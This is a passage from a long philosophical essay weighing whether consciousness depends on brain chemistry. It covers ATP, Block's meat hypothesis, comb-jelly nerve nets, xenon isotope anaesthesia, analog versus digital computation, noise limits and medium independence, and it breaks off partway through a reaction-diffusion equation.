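This history doesn't refute the substance claim, because dopamine could be in the brain for purely historical reasons and still add something to experience. But if it is there for those reasons, its presence in so many brains isn't evidence that it adds anything.

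### The several jobs of ATP

Changing a molecule and its receptors together is much harder when the molecule has several functions, as ATP does. ATP is adenosine with a chain of three phosphate groups attached. Cells get energy by splitting phosphate off the end of the chain, and neurons use much of that energy to pump sodium and potassium back across their membranes after they fire. Cells also use ATP to make cyclic AMP, the messenger whose levels dopamine receptors raise or lower.

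Outside the cell, ATP acts as a signal by binding to its own receptors. Enzymes then turn it into adenosine, as in the mouse and fish experiments described earlier. Adenosine acts on different receptors and often makes neurons less active. Caffeine keeps people alert by blocking some of these adenosine receptors.

Suppose an engineer wanted to replace ATP with another molecule, X. X would have to power the pumps, supply the raw material for cyclic AMP and activate ATP's receptors. It would also have to break down, at the right speed, into something that activates adenosine's receptors. The engineer could redesign the pumps, enzymes and receptors to suit X, but many of those proteins have other functions, so changing them would require further changes elsewhere. Cao has this kind of case in mind when she writes, in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, that the brain's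 metabolic and informational processes are "inextricably intertwined".

The link between ATP's functions may also matter. When a patch of the brain works hard, it uses a lot of ATP, and adenosine tends to build up around the cells and reduce their activity, which helps limit further ATP use. An ordinary computer simulating this would store the ATP level as a number, but it would run on mains power, so a simulated shortage would not slow the processor. The program would need separate instructions to weaken the simulated pumps and to raise the simulated adenosine, and a programmer could delete either one and keep the other.

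In a living neuron, the signal about energy comes from the supply that keeps the neuron running. A critic might say that this link is essential and has been lost here, but a device without any ATP could have it too. For example, artificial neurons could share a battery whose voltage drops when they work hard. The drop would slow their circuits and also lower their gain, so one quantity would again be both fuel and signal. The two roles are also partly separable in the brain, because caffeine interferes with the adenosine signal without taking away the fuel.

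So ATP strongly supports the profile claim. Its causal profile is so complicated that perhaps no other molecule could match it in a living body. Even if none could, that wouldn't show that ATP contributes anything beyond its profile.

### Block's meat hypothesis

Ned Block's *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025) makes the most careful recent case for the mechanism claim. Block begins by distinguishing a role from its realiser. Glass and cast iron, for instance, are both fragile, but glass is fragile because of its disordered molecular structure and cast iron because of tiny cracks.

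Block thinks computational functionalists have neglected an equally plausible rival view, which he calls the meat hypothesis. It holds that consciousness also depends on the biological mechanisms that carry out the brain's computations. He calls these mechanisms "subcomputational". The name "meat hypothesis" comes from a comic short story in which machines exploring the universe are appalled to discover beings who think with meat.

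The word "meat" makes Block's view sound closer to the substance claim than it is. In a conversation with the physicist Sean Carroll in January 2026, Block said, "I am not a substrate dependence person", and contrasted himself with Seth, who puts more weight on the material. Neurons work by moving ions such as calcium, potassium and chloride. Block allowed that other ions, or even something made of silicon, might work if the mechanism were similar enough. He gave the computational view and his own a probability of 50% each.

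Block's view matters most when we extrapolate from humans to other candidates for consciousness. A sophisticated AI system looks like a better candidate than an insect if we go by computation, but a worse one if we go by mechanism, because the insect has neurons that work much like ours. Block says we have no reason to prefer either basis.

In a blog post on the paper, *Does consciousness require biology?*, a functionalist replies that every realiser also has a role at a lower level. An ion channel, for example, realises the role of letting current into a neuron at a certain voltage. But its ability to open at that voltage is also a causal role, which the electrically charged parts of a protein realise. The dispute is then about which level of organisation matters.

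Block expected this reply. He argues that if we keep looking at lower levels, we eventually reach something that isn't computational, unless physics itself is computational at every level. This is a fair answer to a computational functionalist, but it is weaker against a functionalist who never said that the organisation had to be computational, because a non-computational process still has causes and effects, and another material might reproduce them.

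Block's concession about ions is a bigger problem for him. He suggests that changes in the mix of ions and transmitters between neurons might be part of the mechanism that matters. If the particular ions don't matter, he needs to say what a brain with different ions would share with ours that a circuit carrying electrons would lack. It can't just be the computation, because then he would be accepting the view he opposes. Block accepts that explaining why biology matters would take a breakthrough. The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has made a similar complaint, which the blog post sums up as "Where's the mechanism?"

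In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism and reads Block as exploring both. In the first, computers can't achieve some of the broad abilities of conscious animals. In the second, computers can achieve those abilities but still lack the fine-grained processes that consciousness requires. If chemistry matters because it makes learning possible, for example, Block's argument belongs with the first version and wouldn't apply to a machine that could learn equally well by other means.

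### Evidence from comb jellies

Block's main evidence comes from comb jellies, or ctenophores, transparent sea animals whose lineage may have been the first to branch off from all other living animals. He says that in at least one stage of life their nervous system is entirely electrical, except for the chemical synapses that connect it to sensory cells and to the cells that produce movement. He told Carroll that this lineage was an evolutionary dead end. Animals that combined electrical and chemical signalling, however, gave rise to insects, octopuses and mammals, which include all the most plausible candidates for consciousness. Block suggests that the combination may have led to consciousness, though he calls this speculation.

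The anatomy supports his argument less than this suggests. His source is *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems*, by Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023). They used electron microscopes to reconstruct part of the nerve net under the skin of a one-day-old comb jelly, including five of its neurons. The five were fused within one continuous membrane, and the researchers found no chemical or electrical synapses between them. They also injected one cell of a two-cell embryo with a dye that spreads through membranes, and later found the dye in nerve-net cells throughout the animal, as they would expect if the cells were joined.

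Burkhardt and colleagues did not show that the net's signals are electrical. The neurons have active genes for the ion channels that electrical signals would need, but they are also full of vesicles, some of which contain neuropeptides. The researchers speculate that the net may release chemicals from many points along its length, without synapses. Signals travel more slowly in comb jellies than in the nerve nets of other animals, which fits this idea. If this idea is right, the net relies heavily on chemicals that spread, so it is a poor example of a nervous system without chemistry.

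Later work found a second fused net in the organ that comb jellies use to sense gravity. According to The Transmitter's *First nerve-net connectome shows how evolutionarily ancient nervous system coordinates movement*, this net has only three neurons. These neurons form synapses onto the cells that help the animal balance but receive none from them. The researchers think the net may instead pick up chemical cues from diffusing neuropeptides. Both studies looked at young animals of the same species, and adults may differ.

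Biologists also disagree about where comb jellies belong on the family tree. Scientific American reports that studies since 2008 have alternated between putting comb jellies and sponges at the root. Block told Carroll that he had heard of new evidence against comb jellies being there. A paper in November 2025 favoured sponges, but *Science* retracted it in February 2026 after the researchers reported errors in their analysis. The retraction removes one objection to Block's version of the history but doesn't establish that he is right. He doesn't need comb jellies to have come first, since he thinks they were a dead end either way.

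"Dead end" is also a strange description of comb jellies, which have survived for hundreds of millions of years, as a listener pointed out below the interview. Block presumably means that they did not give rise to animals with complex behaviour. But they are a single lineage that differs from insects and mammals in many ways besides its synapses, so the synapses may not be the reason, and nobody knows whether comb jellies feel anything.

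Even if Block is right about the anatomy and the history, there is a simpler explanation of why complex animals use chemical synapses. Godfrey-Smith suggests that a purely electrical nervous system might be fast but would struggle to rewire itself through experience. Changing the strength of chemical synapses is a good way to learn. At the other extreme, he cites the biologist Gáspár Jékely's idea of a "chemical brain" that broadcasts many signalling chemicals and has no targeted connections, which might work well in a simple animal that didn't need to react quickly. An animal that has to be both fast and adaptable would therefore almost inevitably combine the two kinds of signal. Thagard adds that chemical synapses can amplify a signal and let a neuron weigh many excitatory and inhibitory inputs against each other. Block considers both inhibition and learning, but admits that some electrical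 synapses can inhibit too.

We can compare the two explanations with Bayes's rule. Let *M* be the hypothesis that experience requires an electrochemical mechanism, and *L* the hypothesis that such a mechanism only helps animals to learn and behave flexibly. Let *E* be the evidence that behaviourally complex animals have electrochemical nervous systems. Then:

*P*(*M* | *E*) / *P*(*L* | *E*) = [*P*(*M*) / *P*(*L*)] × [*P*(*E* | *M*) / *P*(*E* | *L*)]

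The evidence favours *M* only if the last fraction is greater than 1. It probably isn't, because *L* predicts *E* directly, while *M* predicts it only if experience itself helped animals to become complex. Someone who started at 50% for each hypothesis, as Block does for his two views, therefore has no reason to move towards *M*.

Godfrey-Smith also doesn't see how the back-and-forth between electrical and chemical signals would help to explain experience, though he accepts that it may be a good design for a nervous system. He thinks his own candidate, large-scale rhythms in brain activity, does better, because many influences can alter a rhythm at once, much as mood, sounds and bodily feelings all affect a single moment of experience. Block has asked him why, in that case, the flicker of electric lights doesn't have obvious effects on experience. Godfrey-Smith called this a good question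 but did not answer it.

### Replacing one molecule with another

Researchers and evolution have already replaced some of the molecules in nervous systems. These cases test more directly whether a particular chemical is necessary, though each replacement leaves most of the surrounding chemistry unchanged.

Orexin is a neuropeptide that helps keep people awake. In narcolepsy type 1, people lose most of the neurons that make it, and they fall asleep repeatedly during the day. Oveporexton, a drug that can be taken as a pill, is not a peptide but activates one of orexin's two receptors. Dauvilliers and colleagues (2025) gave 112 people with the condition either the drug or a placebo for eight weeks, and measured how long they could stay awake in a quiet, dimly lit room. With two milligrams twice a day, the average time rose by 23.5 minutes, while with placebo it fell by 1.2 minutes. Insomnia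 was the most common side effect. In July 2025 the manufacturer, Takeda, announced that two larger trials had also met their goals.

Oveporexton replaces orexin but leaves its receptor, and the receptor's effects inside the cell, unchanged. A pill can't reproduce the moment-to-moment changes in orexin neurons' activity, but the patients still became much more wakeful. Narcolepsy itself is even stronger evidence that orexin isn't necessary for experience. People with the disease have very little orexin, and when they are awake they see, feel pain and describe their lives like anyone else. This evidence doesn't extend to dopamine or serotonin, which nobody has removed so completely from a human brain.

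Scientists can change the receptor as well as the molecule. In 2007, Armbruster and colleagues altered human acetylcholine receptors by evolving them in yeast. Two small changes made the receptors almost unresponsive to acetylcholine and very responsive to a synthetic drug, clozapine-N-oxide. Neuroscientists now put such receptors into chosen neurons in mice and use the drug to excite or silence those neurons. The cell responds much as it would if its natural receptors were active, even though both the molecule and the part of the receptor it binds to are different. This fits Dennett's point that a signal needs a molecule and a receptor that match. But the proteins inside the cell, the ion channels and all of the cell's other transmitters stay the same. The body also converts some of the drug into clozapine, an antipsychotic that acts on many natural receptors, so some of the drug's effects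 on behaviour may not come from the engineered receptors.

A much broader replacement has evolved in insects, which have little or no noradrenaline and use octopamine for many of the same purposes. The two molecules differ by a single oxygen atom. Octopamine prepares a locust's muscles for flight and releases fuel for them, and it makes insects more aroused, much as noradrenaline does in vertebrates. In fruit-fly larvae, octopamine and a related chemical also act on glia. They raise calcium in astrocytes, which then quieten dopamine neurons by a route that involves adenosine receptors. Noradrenaline does something very similar in fish.

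This is good evidence that different molecules can have the same broad role throughout a nervous system. But noradrenaline and octopamine both seem to be ancient, and some living worms use both, so insects probably kept one of two existing systems instead of putting a new molecule into an old one. The two systems' receptors are also related and work through similar machinery. We don't know whether insects feel anything, and even if they do, we can't compare a fly's arousal with a person's.

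In all of these cases, a defender of the substance claim can say that the molecule that matters is one that wasn't replaced. If orexin is replaceable, perhaps dopamine isn't, and if dopamine is also replaceable, perhaps the ions aren't. The claim becomes less attractive as the list of replaceable molecules grows, but no single replacement can refute it. These cases count even less against the mechanism claim, because every one of these brains still runs on chemical and electrical signals.

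Block described to Carroll another exchange of molecules, one that might change experience while leaving behaviour almost normal. The human eye tells red from green mainly by using two types of cone cell, each with its own pigment. One genetic variant puts the first pigment in both types, and another puts the second pigment in both. Either variant alone makes someone red-green colour-blind. A person with both variants would have the two pigments swapped. If the cones were otherwise connected as usual, Block thinks, this person might see red where others see green. Calculations suggest that such people exist, but nobody has identified one, and they would have no way of knowing they were unusual.

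The exchange changes the functional organisation as well as the chemistry. Light that normally produces a strong response in one pathway now produces it in the other, so a ripe tomato affects the rest of the brain by a different causal route. A functionalist who counts these internal routes as part of the function can accept that the experience might change too, so the case doesn't show that experience depends on chemistry rather than function.

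### Xenon isotopes and anaesthesia

Isotopes allow an even finer substitution. Isotopes of an element have different numbers of neutrons but the same number of protons and electrons, so their chemistry is almost identical. Some also differ in nuclear spin, a quantum property that makes a nucleus behave like a tiny magnet. Xenon is useful here because it is an anaesthetic gas that forms hardly any chemical compounds, and only two of its stable isotopes have nuclear spin.

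Li and colleagues (2018), in *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, tested four isotopes on 80 mice, 20 for each. They looked for the concentration at which half the mice stopped turning themselves over when placed on their backs, a standard sign of unconsciousness in rodents. Xenon is too weak to do this easily by itself, so the mice also breathed 0.5% isoflurane, a stronger anaesthetic. The team then calculated how much xenon would have been necessary without it:

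| Isotope | Nuclear spin | Concentration needed with isoflurane | Calculated concentration alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15% | 70% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16% | 72% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22% | 99% |
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23% | 105% |

The isotopes with spin were weaker anaesthetics, so mice needed roughly 45% more of them. The figure of 105% means that pure xenon-129 at normal pressure would not quite have been enough to anaesthetise half the mice. The team calculated that an electric field distorts the electrons of all four isotopes to the same degree, so this property, called polarisability, cannot explain the difference. They suggested that nuclear spin might take part in conscious processing and partly counteract the anaesthetic.

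The calculation for xenon alone assumes that the effects of the two anaesthetics add together. Isoflurane provided nearly four fifths of the anaesthetic effect, so the team had to multiply the measured xenon concentrations by about 4.6, which also multiplied any errors. The amount of spin made little difference, since xenon-131 and xenon-129 had similar effects. A single experiment with 20 mice per isotope is weak evidence for such a surprising result, and other laboratories would need to find the same difference before anyone based a theory of consciousness on it.

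Even if the difference is real, it would not support the substance claim. The mice behaved differently, so the isotopes must have had different effects on their bodies. This could happen without involving consciousness directly, because nuclear spin can influence some chemical reactions through the spins of nearby electrons. Smith and colleagues (2021) modelled how xenon might affect the brain in this way. A functionalist would then have to add nuclear spin to xenon's causal profile, and an adequate model of anaesthesia might need a variable for it.

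## The claim that continuous concentration matters

Dopamine levels seem to vary smoothly in brain tissue, while a digital computer has to round them to values it can store. Some critics conclude that a computer can't reproduce everything the brain does with its chemicals. Others think the smoothness itself matters to experience, even if it doesn't help the brain do anything.

Critics of both kinds often say that brains are analog and computers are digital. But an analog quantity doesn't have to be continuous.

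### Continuous and analog

*Analog Computation and Representation* (Maley, 2020) defines an analog representation as one whose physical magnitude rises or falls with the quantity it represents. In a mercury thermometer, for example, the column gets taller as the temperature rises. A digital thermometer shows numerals instead, and when the temperature rises from 29 to 30 degrees, the second numeral drops from 9 to 0. Similarly, an analog computer can represent 29 by putting 29 volts on a single wire, while a digital computer uses the binary numeral 11101, with a separate high or low voltage for each digit.

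This definition does not require smooth change. A clock hand that ticks is still analog, because a larger angle represents a later time. An hourglass is analog whether it contains liquid or grains of sand. Maley also found that mid-twentieth-century engineers built analog computers with rotating switches, which made a voltage jump from one level to another. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) traces the word "analog" to computing by analogy, and adds that most of the analog machines people built were hybrids.

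By Maley's definition, dopamine is an analog representation wherever its concentration rises with something it represents, such as how much better a reward was than expected. Dopamine comes in whole molecules, so it is more like the sand than the liquid. Maley thinks firing rates are analog too, since a neuron may fire faster to represent a louder sound or a wider angle of the elbow.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Sonya Bahar (2013) use "analog" and "digital" differently. They hold that analog computation needs continuous signals and digital computation needs strings of digits. On their view, a train of spikes is neither, because it consists of separate events but affects other neurons through graded properties such as its rate. They conclude that neural computation is a third kind. In *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* (The Brains Blog, 2021), Piccinini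 adds that the properties that matter, such as the frequency and timing of signals, are multiply realisable.

The disagreement is partly about the word "analog", since Maley also thinks that the brain isn't a digital computer. Both views are compatible with a digital computer predicting what the brain will do. If experience requires only analog representation in Maley's sense, a device with stepped voltages could have experiences.

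### What infinite precision would allow

In theory, a system that uses perfectly continuous quantities could compute things that no digital computer can. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved this for networks of simple artificial neurons in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (1994). If every connection strength in such a network is a fraction, the network can compute only what an ordinary computer can. But if the strengths can be any real numbers, including ones whose decimals never end or repeat, it can answer questions that no computer program can.

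It does this by storing the answers in a connection strength. The best-known question that no program can answer in general is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Number all the programs, and let

*w* = 0.*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃…

where the digit *d*ₙ is 1 if program *n* stops and 0 if it doesn't. A network can read these digits by multiplying *w* by ten, recording and removing the whole-number part, and repeating. Siegelmann and Sontag used a more careful code, but the principle is the same. The network hasn't solved the halting problem, because all the answers were in *w* from the start. To get the thousandth answer right, *w* also has to be accurate to about one part in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

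Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards similarly showed that some equations in physics, including the wave equation, have solutions that start in a state a computer can calculate and later reach one it can't. Gandy examined one of their simpler examples in *On the impossibility of using analogue machines to calculate non-computable functions* (1993).

A computer can list the programs that stop by running all programs side by side and recording each one when it stops. Suppose a curve has a small, smooth step at *x* = 2⁻ʲ for each program *j* that stops, and the step rises by less than 2⁻ⁿ if the program is *n*th on the list. If program *j* never stops, the curve is flat at that point. A computer can calculate the curve's height to any accuracy, because programs far down the list add almost nothing to it. But it can't calculate the slope in general, because even very low steps can be steep if they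 are narrow enough, and knowing the slope at 2⁻ʲ would reveal whether program *j* ever stops. An electrical circuit that responds to the slope of its input might therefore seem able to solve the halting problem.

Gandy replied that the circuit would need an input that matched the curve to within the height of the smallest relevant step. Nobody can calculate in advance how far down the list a program might appear, so nobody could tell an engineer how precise to make the input. Anyone who knew a limit wouldn't need the circuit, because an ordinary computer could produce the list up to that point and check it. Amplifying the signal wouldn't help, because the engineer wouldn't know how much to amplify it.

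According to *Analog Computing for the 21st Century* (2023), even "precision" analog computers are accurate only to about one part in 10,000. At that precision, a machine would miss every step beyond about the thirteenth program on the list. Reaching the fiftieth would take a precision of about one part in 10¹⁵.

Campero and colleagues cite Pour-El and Richards for the claim that analog computers can solve some equations that digital ones can't, though they add that nobody knows whether brains do this. Gandy's argument makes even the claim about analog computers doubtful, but he presented it as a challenge to anyone proposing such a machine, not as a proof that covers every possible one. It also concerns what people can design, and nobody designed the brain. Evolution might have produced a useful value that no engineer could specify, but the brain could use that value's later digits only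 if random variation were small enough not to obscure them.

### What noise does to the extra power

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (1998), Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that if an analog system computes in discrete steps, even a tiny amount of noise at each step reduces its computational power to that of a finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine with a finite number of possible states.

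Roughly, this is because noise makes nearby states hard to tell apart. Suppose a system's values must stay between 0 and 1, and each step adds a small random error. Two values that differ by much less than the typical error will lead to nearly the same range of outcomes, so the system can't reliably respond differently to them. Only a finite number of values between 0 and 1 can be far enough apart for the system to distinguish them reliably. The thousandth digit of *w* would still exist, but it wouldn't reliably affect the result.

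A finite automaton is weaker than the idealised computers of mathematics, which have unlimited memory. For example, it can't check whether a string of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets if the string can be any length. But every real digital computer has limited memory too, so this weakness gives brains no advantage over computers.

The theorem does not fully rule out the critic's view, because it applies to systems that change in separate steps and have to give reliable answers, while the brain changes in continuous time and often makes mistakes. The finite number of states could also be far too large for any practical computer. But noise would make it very hard for a brain to use infinitely precise values, as Chalmers argued in his exchange with Godfrey-Smith about copying neurons.

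### Counting the molecules

We can estimate how precise a dopamine signal could be by counting molecules. A concentration of one nanomolar is about 0.6 molecules per cubic micrometre. At 10 nanomolar, a cube of fluid with sides of 10 micrometres (1,000 cubic micrometres) contains about 6,000 dopamine molecules on average.

The actual number varies as molecules move in and out. If they do so independently, the typical variation is the square root of the average, which here is about 78. A cell that counted 6,000 molecules therefore couldn't distinguish an average of 6,000 from one of 6,050.

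The variation is smaller at lower concentrations, so more levels fit into the lower part of the range. If neighbouring levels are one typical variation apart, the number of levels between zero and *N* molecules is:

∫₀ᴺ d*n*/√*n* = 2√*N*

For 6,000 molecules this gives about 155 levels, so a cell could get a little over 7 bits of information about the concentration from one reading. Seven bits can distinguish 128 values.

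Most of the assumptions behind this figure push it upward. Levels this close together are easy to confuse, and placing them four times as far apart would leave about 39 levels, or a little over 5 bits. The calculation also assumes that the cell detects every molecule, whereas real receptors detect only the molecules that bind to them. A receptor that responded only to the nearest cubic micrometre would have about six molecules to detect, which allows about five levels. Dopamine also leaves vesicles thousands of molecules at a time, so the number of molecules present probably varies more than it would if each arrived independently. On the other hand, higher concentrations near a release site would allow more levels.

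A cell can measure concentration more precisely by averaging several readings, as long as different molecules have drifted into the region between one reading and the next. Averaging *M* independent readings divides the random variation by √*M*, so a hundred readings would let the cell distinguish about 1,550 levels, or 10 to 11 bits. But each further bit requires four times as many readings. If the molecules take about a tenth of a second to be replaced, gaining ten bits beyond the original seven would take more than a day, and the concentration would have changed long before then.

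The size of the brain is a bigger obstacle to simulating dopamine than precision is, since an ordinary computer stores numbers with about 53 bits of precision. The fluid between cells takes up about a fifth of the brain's volume, or roughly 240 billion regions of 1,000 cubic micrometres each. At 7 bits per region, a single snapshot of one chemical would fill about 210 gigabytes, and a simulation would have to update it many times a second for every chemical that matters. This would take a lot of computing power, but the practical difficulty comes from the amount of data, not from concentration being continuous.

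### Why a chaotic simulation can still be a good one

Rounding errors far smaller than the noise could still matter if the brain magnifies them. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change how the whole system behaves. Campero and colleagues describe an argument by Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions among the brain, the body and the environment. Computers can only approximate the equations for such systems, and engineers usually try to suppress chaos in computers.

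A simple rule shows what chaos prevents and what it leaves possible. Start with a number *x* between 0 and 1, and keep replacing it as follows:

*x* ← 4*x*(1 − *x*)

If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.3000001, the difference between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about two dozen steps the runs are unrelated. But over a long time, both spend about a third of their steps below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75, as do runs from nearly every other starting number. A slightly inaccurate simulation can therefore be useless for predicting the thousandth value and still show accurately how the system usually behaves.

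For certain chaotic systems, mathematicians can prove that every slightly inaccurate run stays close to an exact run from a slightly different starting point. The simulation then shows how the real system could have behaved, though not how it did behave.

This doesn't hold for all chaotic systems, and rounding can ruin a simulation. Suppose a program repeatedly doubles *x* and drops the whole-number part. In exact arithmetic, most starting numbers never settle into a repeating pattern. On an ordinary computer, each doubling uses up one binary digit, so *x* usually reaches zero within about 53 steps and stays there. Adding a tiny random amount at each step prevents this and would also make the simulation more like a noisy brain. But nobody has proved that a simulated brain would behave typically, so modellers would have to compare its behaviour with that of real brains.

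Landgrebe and Smith would need a reason to think that experience depends on the brain following one exact course. If a few dopamine molecules in a chaotic brain had moved slightly differently, its activity would soon have taken a different course, yet nobody thinks the person would have lost consciousness. A simulation of someone's brain might soon have different thoughts from that person, but this doesn't show that it would have no experience.

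### Biological computationalism

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru give continuity a more central place in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, where they propose a view they call biological computationalism. They accept that the brain computes, but argue that it does so very differently from a digital computer and that consciousness may depend on the difference.

They describe the brain's computation as hybrid because it combines discrete events with continuous change. Spikes occur against a background of changing voltages, chemical gradients and electric fields, and each spike alters that background. Some neurons don't spike and instead signal through graded voltages, which can carry more information per second than spikes. Electric fields also make nearby neurons slightly more or less likely to fire, even when no synapse connects them.

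Milinkovic and Aru also argue that the scales of this computation are inseparable. In their summary for Research in Estonia, they write that in biology "the algorithm is the substrate". A programmer can usually ignore a computer's transistors, because the same program runs on many different chips. Milinkovic and Aru think nobody can separate the computation from the hardware this way in the brain, because changing an ion channel changes the computation itself.

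Finally, they think the computation is metabolically grounded, meaning that limited energy shapes what the brain computes and how. Milinkovic gives the example of neurons that save energy by adjusting their potassium channels when they don't need to fire quickly. He thinks limited energy also explains why the scales are inseparable, because the brain doesn't have enough energy to run separate machinery for each scale.

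Milinkovic says that digital systems only approximate the continuity that biological systems have. But he and Aru don't claim that only living things could be conscious. They suggest that chips modelled on the brain, or devices that compute with fluids or fields, might have the right kind of computation. Milinkovic also says their three conditions are at best necessary for consciousness, not sufficient. Their view therefore threatens the idea of conscious digital computers more than it threatens substrate independence.

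The evidence about graded voltages does little to show that continuity is essential. Researchers measured how much information those voltages carry and found a finite number of bits per second. A digital signal with enough bits could carry as much.

Milinkovic's own research provides more direct evidence about consciousness. He and his colleagues used a statistical measure of how closely the brain's large-scale activity depends on its small-scale activity. The dependence was stronger in people who were awake than in people who were in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon. This fits the idea that consciousness involves close links between scales. But the dependence was also weaker in REM sleep, when people often have vivid dreams, so it doesn't simply track whether someone is having experiences. The research also doesn't test whether a digital simulation would be conscious,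 because the measure depends on statistical patterns in brain activity, and an accurate simulation would show nearly the same patterns.

### Replies to biological computationalism

The blogger at SelfAwarePatterns thinks Milinkovic and Aru exaggerate the difference between analog and digital. People happily listen to digital copies of analog recordings, and like Chalmers, the blogger thinks a copy only has to be as exact as the original's noise allows. A commenter objected that a recording only plays back fixed data, while a brain responds to events. This is a fair criticism of the example, but a digital flight controller also responds to events, and it works even though it rounds every measurement.

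SelfAwarePatterns also questions the contrast between software and hardware. A running program is a physical arrangement of a computer's memory and circuits, so in that sense the algorithm is the substrate in a computer too. Computers are unusual in how quickly people can rearrange them. According to another comment, loading a program changes a computer in easily reversible ways, while a brain constantly and lastingly changes its own structure. That is a real difference, but Milinkovic and Aru would still need to explain why experience requires lasting changes.

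The neurologist Steven Novella accepts much more of the theory. In NeuroLogica Blog's *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), he agrees that the brain's computation is hybrid and that its hardware and software are inseparable. He says that he and many neuroscientists already thought so. He doubts that limited energy matters to consciousness, since a machine with different limits, or with none, might be conscious too. He thinks a complete simulation of a brain on a powerful enough computer would probably be conscious, though he doesn't see how anyone could be sure.

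Novella's position shows that someone can accept Milinkovic and Aru's description of the brain and reject their conclusion about digital machines. SelfAwarePatterns, crediting Hakwan Lau, asks why consciousness should need this kind of computation when other brain functions, such as controlling movement, don't seem to. The brain controls an arm with the same mixture of spikes, chemicals and fields, but a digital computer can control a robot's arm. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that experience, unlike movement, depends on how the brain gets the result, but that is the claim they need to support.

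### Whether smoothness itself could matter

A critic could still hold that experience requires truly continuous quantities, regardless of what those quantities do. Dopamine concentration would then be an odd example, because the number of molecules in a region changes by whole numbers. The positions of the molecules and the electric fields around them may change continuously, but so do the voltages in a digital computer. When a transistor switches from 0 to 1, its voltage passes through the values in between, and engineers design the rest of the machine so that these values don't affect its output.

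So the critic has to require that a conscious system not only contain a continuous quantity but also be affected by it in what it does next, as a change in dopamine affects a neuron's gain. But this is a requirement about causal organisation, and a non-living analog device could meet it.

The requirement is also hard to believe if the critic insists on strict continuity. Suppose a conscious analog device represents dopamine by a continuous voltage, and engineers make the voltage change in steps a trillion times smaller than its random variation. The device would work as before, and no test of its behaviour would reveal the steps, but it would stop feeling anything if experience requires strict continuity. Physicists do not know whether space and time are continuous at the smallest scales. If they are not, the critic would have to conclude that nobody has ever been conscious. A critic who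 avoids these conclusions by allowing very small steps no longer thinks that continuity itself is essential.

Some conscious thinking seems to depend on discrete steps. *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation* (2026) discusses arithmetic mistakes. A system that added 3.2 and 4.9 by combining two noisy magnitudes would give answers scattered around 8.1, with more scatter for larger numbers. People's errors are rarely like this, which suggests that they are manipulating symbols. The paper treats conscious access, in which information becomes available for thought and report, as a translation from continuous into discrete form. Arithmetic errors are better evidence about what people can report than about how anything feels, so they don't show that raw experience is discrete. But they do make it risky to infer from the brain's continuous chemistry that consciousness must be continuous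 too.

### Computation that depends on its medium

Milinkovic and Aru propose that the brain's algorithm is inseparable from its material. This conflicts with a common definition of computation, which says that computation is always medium-independent, meaning that different physical media could carry it out. The Brains Blog gives the example of Morse code, which works in any medium that allows short signals, long signals and pauses. Digestion is medium-dependent because it involves real food by definition.

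Piccinini and Bahar argue that spikes are medium-independent, partly because a silicon circuit could produce the same pattern of spikes, and they say much the same about neurotransmitters and hormones. Maley (2023) replies in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation* that this shows only that the pattern is multiply realisable. A corkscrew is also multiply realisable, since it can have various designs and be made of various materials, but it isn't medium-independent because its job is to pull out a physical cork.

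Maley thinks Piccinini's definition of medium independence faces a dilemma. If a process qualifies as medium-independent whenever it responds to some physical properties and ignores others, then a door lock computes, because it responds to the heights along a key's edge and ignores the key's colour. If a process qualifies only when its rules are medium-independent by definition, then the brain doesn't compute, because natural systems don't come with definitions. Maley proposes that a system computes when it processes representations and responds to the physical property that does the representing. By this standard, a brain could compute with dopamine concentration, and an artificial device could compute with a voltage that represented the same thing.

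*The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, proposes that some neurotransmitters are part of what the brain computes with, not just a means of passing signals. If so, it says, we might conclude that some of the brain's cognitive operations aren't computations, that the brain isn't a computer in the sense of existing mathematical theories, or that some neural computations depend on their medium. The abstract points out that nobody has shown that neurotransmitters can't have this role, which leaves the possibility open but isn't evidence for it.

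Any of these conclusions would be a problem for computational functionalism if the operations in question also mattered to experience. None of them would refute substrate independence, because neural processes might be like corkscrews, which can be made of steel or hard plastic but can't be replaced by a computer program.

The Brains Blog's *The Case Against Medium Independence* (2024) gives a reason to expect brains to depend on their medium. A medium-independent system ignores most of what its material can do, and so wastes some of its capacity to process information. Electronic computers also use energy on things other than computation, such as cooling fans. Brains must run on very little energy, so evolution would probably have favoured ones that exploited the specific properties of their cells and chemicals. This is a plausible explanation of why brains work as they do, but it gives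 no reason to think a less efficient machine would feel nothing.

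## The claim that physical diffusion and spatial spread matter

Dopamine concentration varies across space as well as time, so a neuron's position affects what it does. If two neurons lie 3 micrometres apart with no synapse between them, dopamine from an axon beside one will also reach the other. At 50 micrometres, almost none would reach it, even if every connection in the circuit were the same. A wiring diagram doesn't show these effects, which may be one reason why the wiring of *C. elegans* predicts its signals so badly.

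A computer can reproduce the effects of position even if the numbers representing neighbouring patches of tissue are stored at opposite ends of a chip, though this can take a lot of computation. It is harder to answer the objection that experience requires a process that really is spread out in space.

### How far a chemical spreads

The concentration of a chemical at any point in the tissue changes because molecules drift in or out, pumps and enzymes remove some, and cells release more. A reaction-diffusion equation adds these up:

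∂*c*/∂*t* = *D*∇²*c* − *kc* + *s*

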